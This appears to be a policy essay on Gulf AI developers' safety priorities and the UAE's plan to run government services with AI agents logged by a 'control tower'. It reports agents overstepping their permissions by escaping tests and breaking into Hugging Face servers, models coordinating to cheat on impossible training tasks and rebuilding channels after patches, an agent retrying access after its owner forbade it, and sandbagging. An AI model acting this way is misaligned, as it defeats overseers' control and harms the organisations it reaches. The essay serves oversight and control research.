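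### Other explanations for the same record

The explanation most favourable to the Gulf developers is that their small models are too weak to do much harm, whatever their goals. This helps explain why QCRI has no test of whether Fanar could escape human control. It doesn't explain the lack of alignment research, because many alignment experiments can be done on small models, as QCRI's study of refusal was. The explanation also becomes weaker each year as the developers release more capable models, such as K2-Horizon.

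Customer demand is probably a bigger reason. A ministry or bank that buys an Arabic chatbot will notice the first time it insults a religion, but may never notice if the model exploits flaws in how its developers score it. If this is right, developers will work on agents' behaviour once customers buy agents. TII announced AgentGuard as Emirati governments were adopting agents, which fits this explanation.

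The shortage of Arabic safety data is another good reason for the focus on content. Some filters that work well in English miss a lot in Arabic, and developers in California have little reason to fix that. Researchers in Doha can fix it better than almost anyone. Misalignment research probably transfers between languages more easily, because a model that cheats on a coding task can do it whatever language the user speaks. QCRI could reasonably leave much of that research to others, which would be a division of labour rather than crowding out. But this works only if somebody checks that the results apply to Fanar.

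Officials' statements show state interest in cybersecurity. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cybersecurity, told a conference in June 2026 that a main risk was organisations adopting AI without following "best practices, international standards" (Khaleej Times, *Top UAE official warns against unsafe AI systems, calls for cyber 'hygiene'*, 2026). An official who thinks this way will fund audits and monitoring before research on deception.

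An interest in social order is a less satisfactory explanation. It fits the Jais 2 safety criteria that reward answers for confirming a country's narrative. But a government that wants models to keep to an official line can also use alignment research. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. A state that wants control over its AI should also be particularly worried about a model that only pretends to obey. Concern for social order could therefore increase spending on alignment methods, though perhaps not on the work outsiders most want.

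The remaining explanation is location. Many of the best-known alignment teams work in or near San Francisco and London, so a Gulf institute would have to persuade people to move or train its own researchers. This is a real obstacle for QCRI, but a weaker excuse for MBZUAI, whose Institute of Foundation Models already has a laboratory in Silicon Valley.

Customer demand, the Arabic data gap and the supply of researchers together seem enough to explain the published record without any crowding out. But these factors can also cause crowding out. For example, a manager who assigns the only available specialist to a filter because a customer wants one may displace a study of deception. Some of this has probably happened at QCRI, where the group is small. There is no good reason yet to believe it has happened at TII, MBZUAI or Humain.

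### Where misuse work helps, and where it stops helping

Misuse work could also make misalignment work easier. People who look for ways around a model's refusals learn to draw out behaviour that the model does not show by default, a skill alignment researchers also need. Agent safeguards such as AgentGuard can help against both misuse and misalignment, and QCRI's interpretability work could be a starting point for studying deception.

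Misuse safety can also depend on misalignment research. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, lists "sandbagging" as a subject for research, meaning that a model behaves differently in a test than in real use, for example by hiding what it can do. If a model can do this, a low score on a biology test is no longer reassuring. Even a developer concerned only with misuse by terrorists would then need some misalignment research to trust its test results.

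Misuse and misalignment can also occur together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights. But the paper treats them separately because the bad intent comes from a different party in each case, and the defences against a hostile person differ a lot from those against a hostile AI.

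Testers look for misuse by sending a model harmful requests. To look for misalignment, they give it a harmless task that it could complete by taking a forbidden shortcut. Better request filters and more training on harmful prompts would do little to stop a model from taking that shortcut.

The two aims may even conflict past a certain point. Methods that make a model do exactly what its operator wants are also useful to an operator with bad intentions. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that an aligned system does not have to be easy to misuse, and that whether alignment techniques increase misuse in practice is an empirical question. It suggests looking for methods that prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over the system's behaviour. One candidate is AI control, which aims to keep even a misaligned model from causing a catastrophe. AI control includes monitoring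 agents and limiting their access, so it would suit Gulf institutions with a background in security.

### The UAE's plan for government by agents

The UAE's plans to use AI agents in government make it hard to accept a common reason for leaving misalignment to others, that it concerns only the companies that build the most advanced models. In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. He described models that can "run an independent series of actions without human intervention", as Mondal reports in *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government sectors*.

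The Cabinet approved a strategy for the plan on 25 November 2026. According to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), the government will train 80,000 federal employees and aims to run at least 90% of its agentic models and systems on secure government infrastructure. It also wants to halve the time government operations take. The Cabinet launched FedAI, a shared platform where federal bodies will develop and run agents. A public assistant called Mira will follow in March 2027.

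The UAE's target of using agentic AI to power half of government operations may mean less than it appears to. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly in *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the target is achievable if it includes services that AI merely assists. He expected fully autonomous decisions in complex areas to remain limited.

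The government has also limited its use of AI agents. Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, said in October that officials had mapped every government service and ruled out about 30% because the consequences of a mistake would be too serious. Every federal agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. Humans and other agents audit the logs. Agents may not make decisions that could affect a person's livelihood, according to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026).

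These precautions are sensible and go further than anything in the published safety work on Falcon or K2, but they leave difficult cases. One of the first federal agents is for tax auditing, and an audit can affect someone's livelihood. The rule holds if the agent only gathers figures for an official to examine, but it fails in practice if a busy official approves whatever the agent recommends.

Some of the models will come from abroad. The National reports that an Abu Dhabi pilot already uses OpenAI's GPT models to check food imports against regulations, though officials make the final decision. The emirate cannot retrain these models as OpenAI can, but it will be exposed to whatever goals they have.

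### Agents that acted without permission in 2026

The Hugging Face break-in was the most serious in a series of incidents. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five known cases in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta left a test environment and reached an outside organisation. Cross also cites a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%).

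Other reports are less certain. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). No court has tested that allegation yet. An earlier article, YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026), says that Australia was investigating an agent that read non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server. If that account is correct, an agent can affect a government that never deployed it.

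Most of these agents were in tests, where developers often push models towards risky behaviour, so the 8% is not an estimate for a passport office. There have also been cases in ordinary use. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* describes a report by NewCore, a security company, that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents tried 31 times in five days to get into its employees' apps. One owner told the agent four times not to act on its own, and the next morning it tried again. None of the attempts succeeded. NewCore has a commercial interest in such reports because it sells protection against these agents. The same article reports that Meta's agent, Muse, read an employee's private messages. Meta called the incidents isolated and blamed hallucinations for several of them. If so, those were errors rather than misalignment.

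Security specialists in the Emirates tend to see such incidents as failures of basic controls. Aleksandar Valjarevic, chief executive of the security company HelpAG, said in Khaleej Times' *As AI agent use grows in the UAE* (2026) that they should not happen "when done properly". He has a point, since OpenAI's agents found a way to the internet that should not have existed.

But the events before the break-in suggest that better controls are only part of the answer. CSIS cites a timeline in which models in training were accidentally given impossible tasks and used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat. OpenAI patched the weaknesses and resumed training, but the models still tended to look for other routes. Within days, agents had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the attack.

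A government agent is also harder to contain than a model in a test, because it needs access to do its job, such as the ability to make purchases. Checking the agent's identity would not prevent it from making a bad decision with that access. Zheng Li, co-founder of the Abu Dhabi company ANSEN, warned in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi firm explores security concerns* (2026) that the next major incident may involve "an authorised agent making the wrong decision with the right credentials".

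### What a deployer can study

A model's developer can examine its training, but usually knows much less about what the model does inside a particular ministry. The control tower could give the UAE data that few alignment researchers have, because it would record months of work by agents with real permissions and deadlines, presumably including some agents working in Arabic.

Scale alone would make the record valuable, because deployers are much better placed than developers to find rare behaviour. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority once in 10,000 tasks. A government that ran a million tasks a month would have about 100 such cases a month. A developer who tested the agent 122 times would most likely see none, and could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 2.5%. The developer would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to lower that limit to 1 in 10,000. The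 numbers of tasks are invented, but the problem is general.

They would have to look for it, though, because the control tower could detect intruders very well without anyone asking why an agent took a step that nobody requested. Researchers could sort these cases into attacks, mistakes and shortcuts that the agent had enough information to recognize as forbidden, then check what the shortcuts have in common, such as an impossible deadline or an instruction that conflicts with a rule.

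The auditors also need testing, because some of them are AI agents, and an auditor built on the same model as the agent it watches may have the same blind spots. The government could plant known violations in the logs and measure how many the auditors find when they share the agent's base model and when they use a different one. It could also compare an agent's logged reasoning with its actions, since the logs are much less useful if the stated reasons are not the real ones.

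FedAI gives Gulf researchers another opportunity because its gateway will offer commercial models and also open-source models hosted on government infrastructure. With open weights, a team from MBZUAI or QCRI could examine what happens inside a model when it breaks a rule in a real task, which an outside customer normally can't do with a closed commercial model. The logs will contain sensitive data, so the researchers might have to work inside government systems and publish only summaries.

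The Cabinet has added a section on AI to federal purchasing rules, which could help with the commercial models. CSIS recommends that American agencies require suppliers to provide recurring evaluations, incident reports and audit logs, and to reassess a model after it changes materially. A buyer as large as the UAE could ask for the same, and for notice before a supplier replaces the model behind an agent. Without that notice, it could mistakenly rely on months of evidence about the old model to judge the new one.
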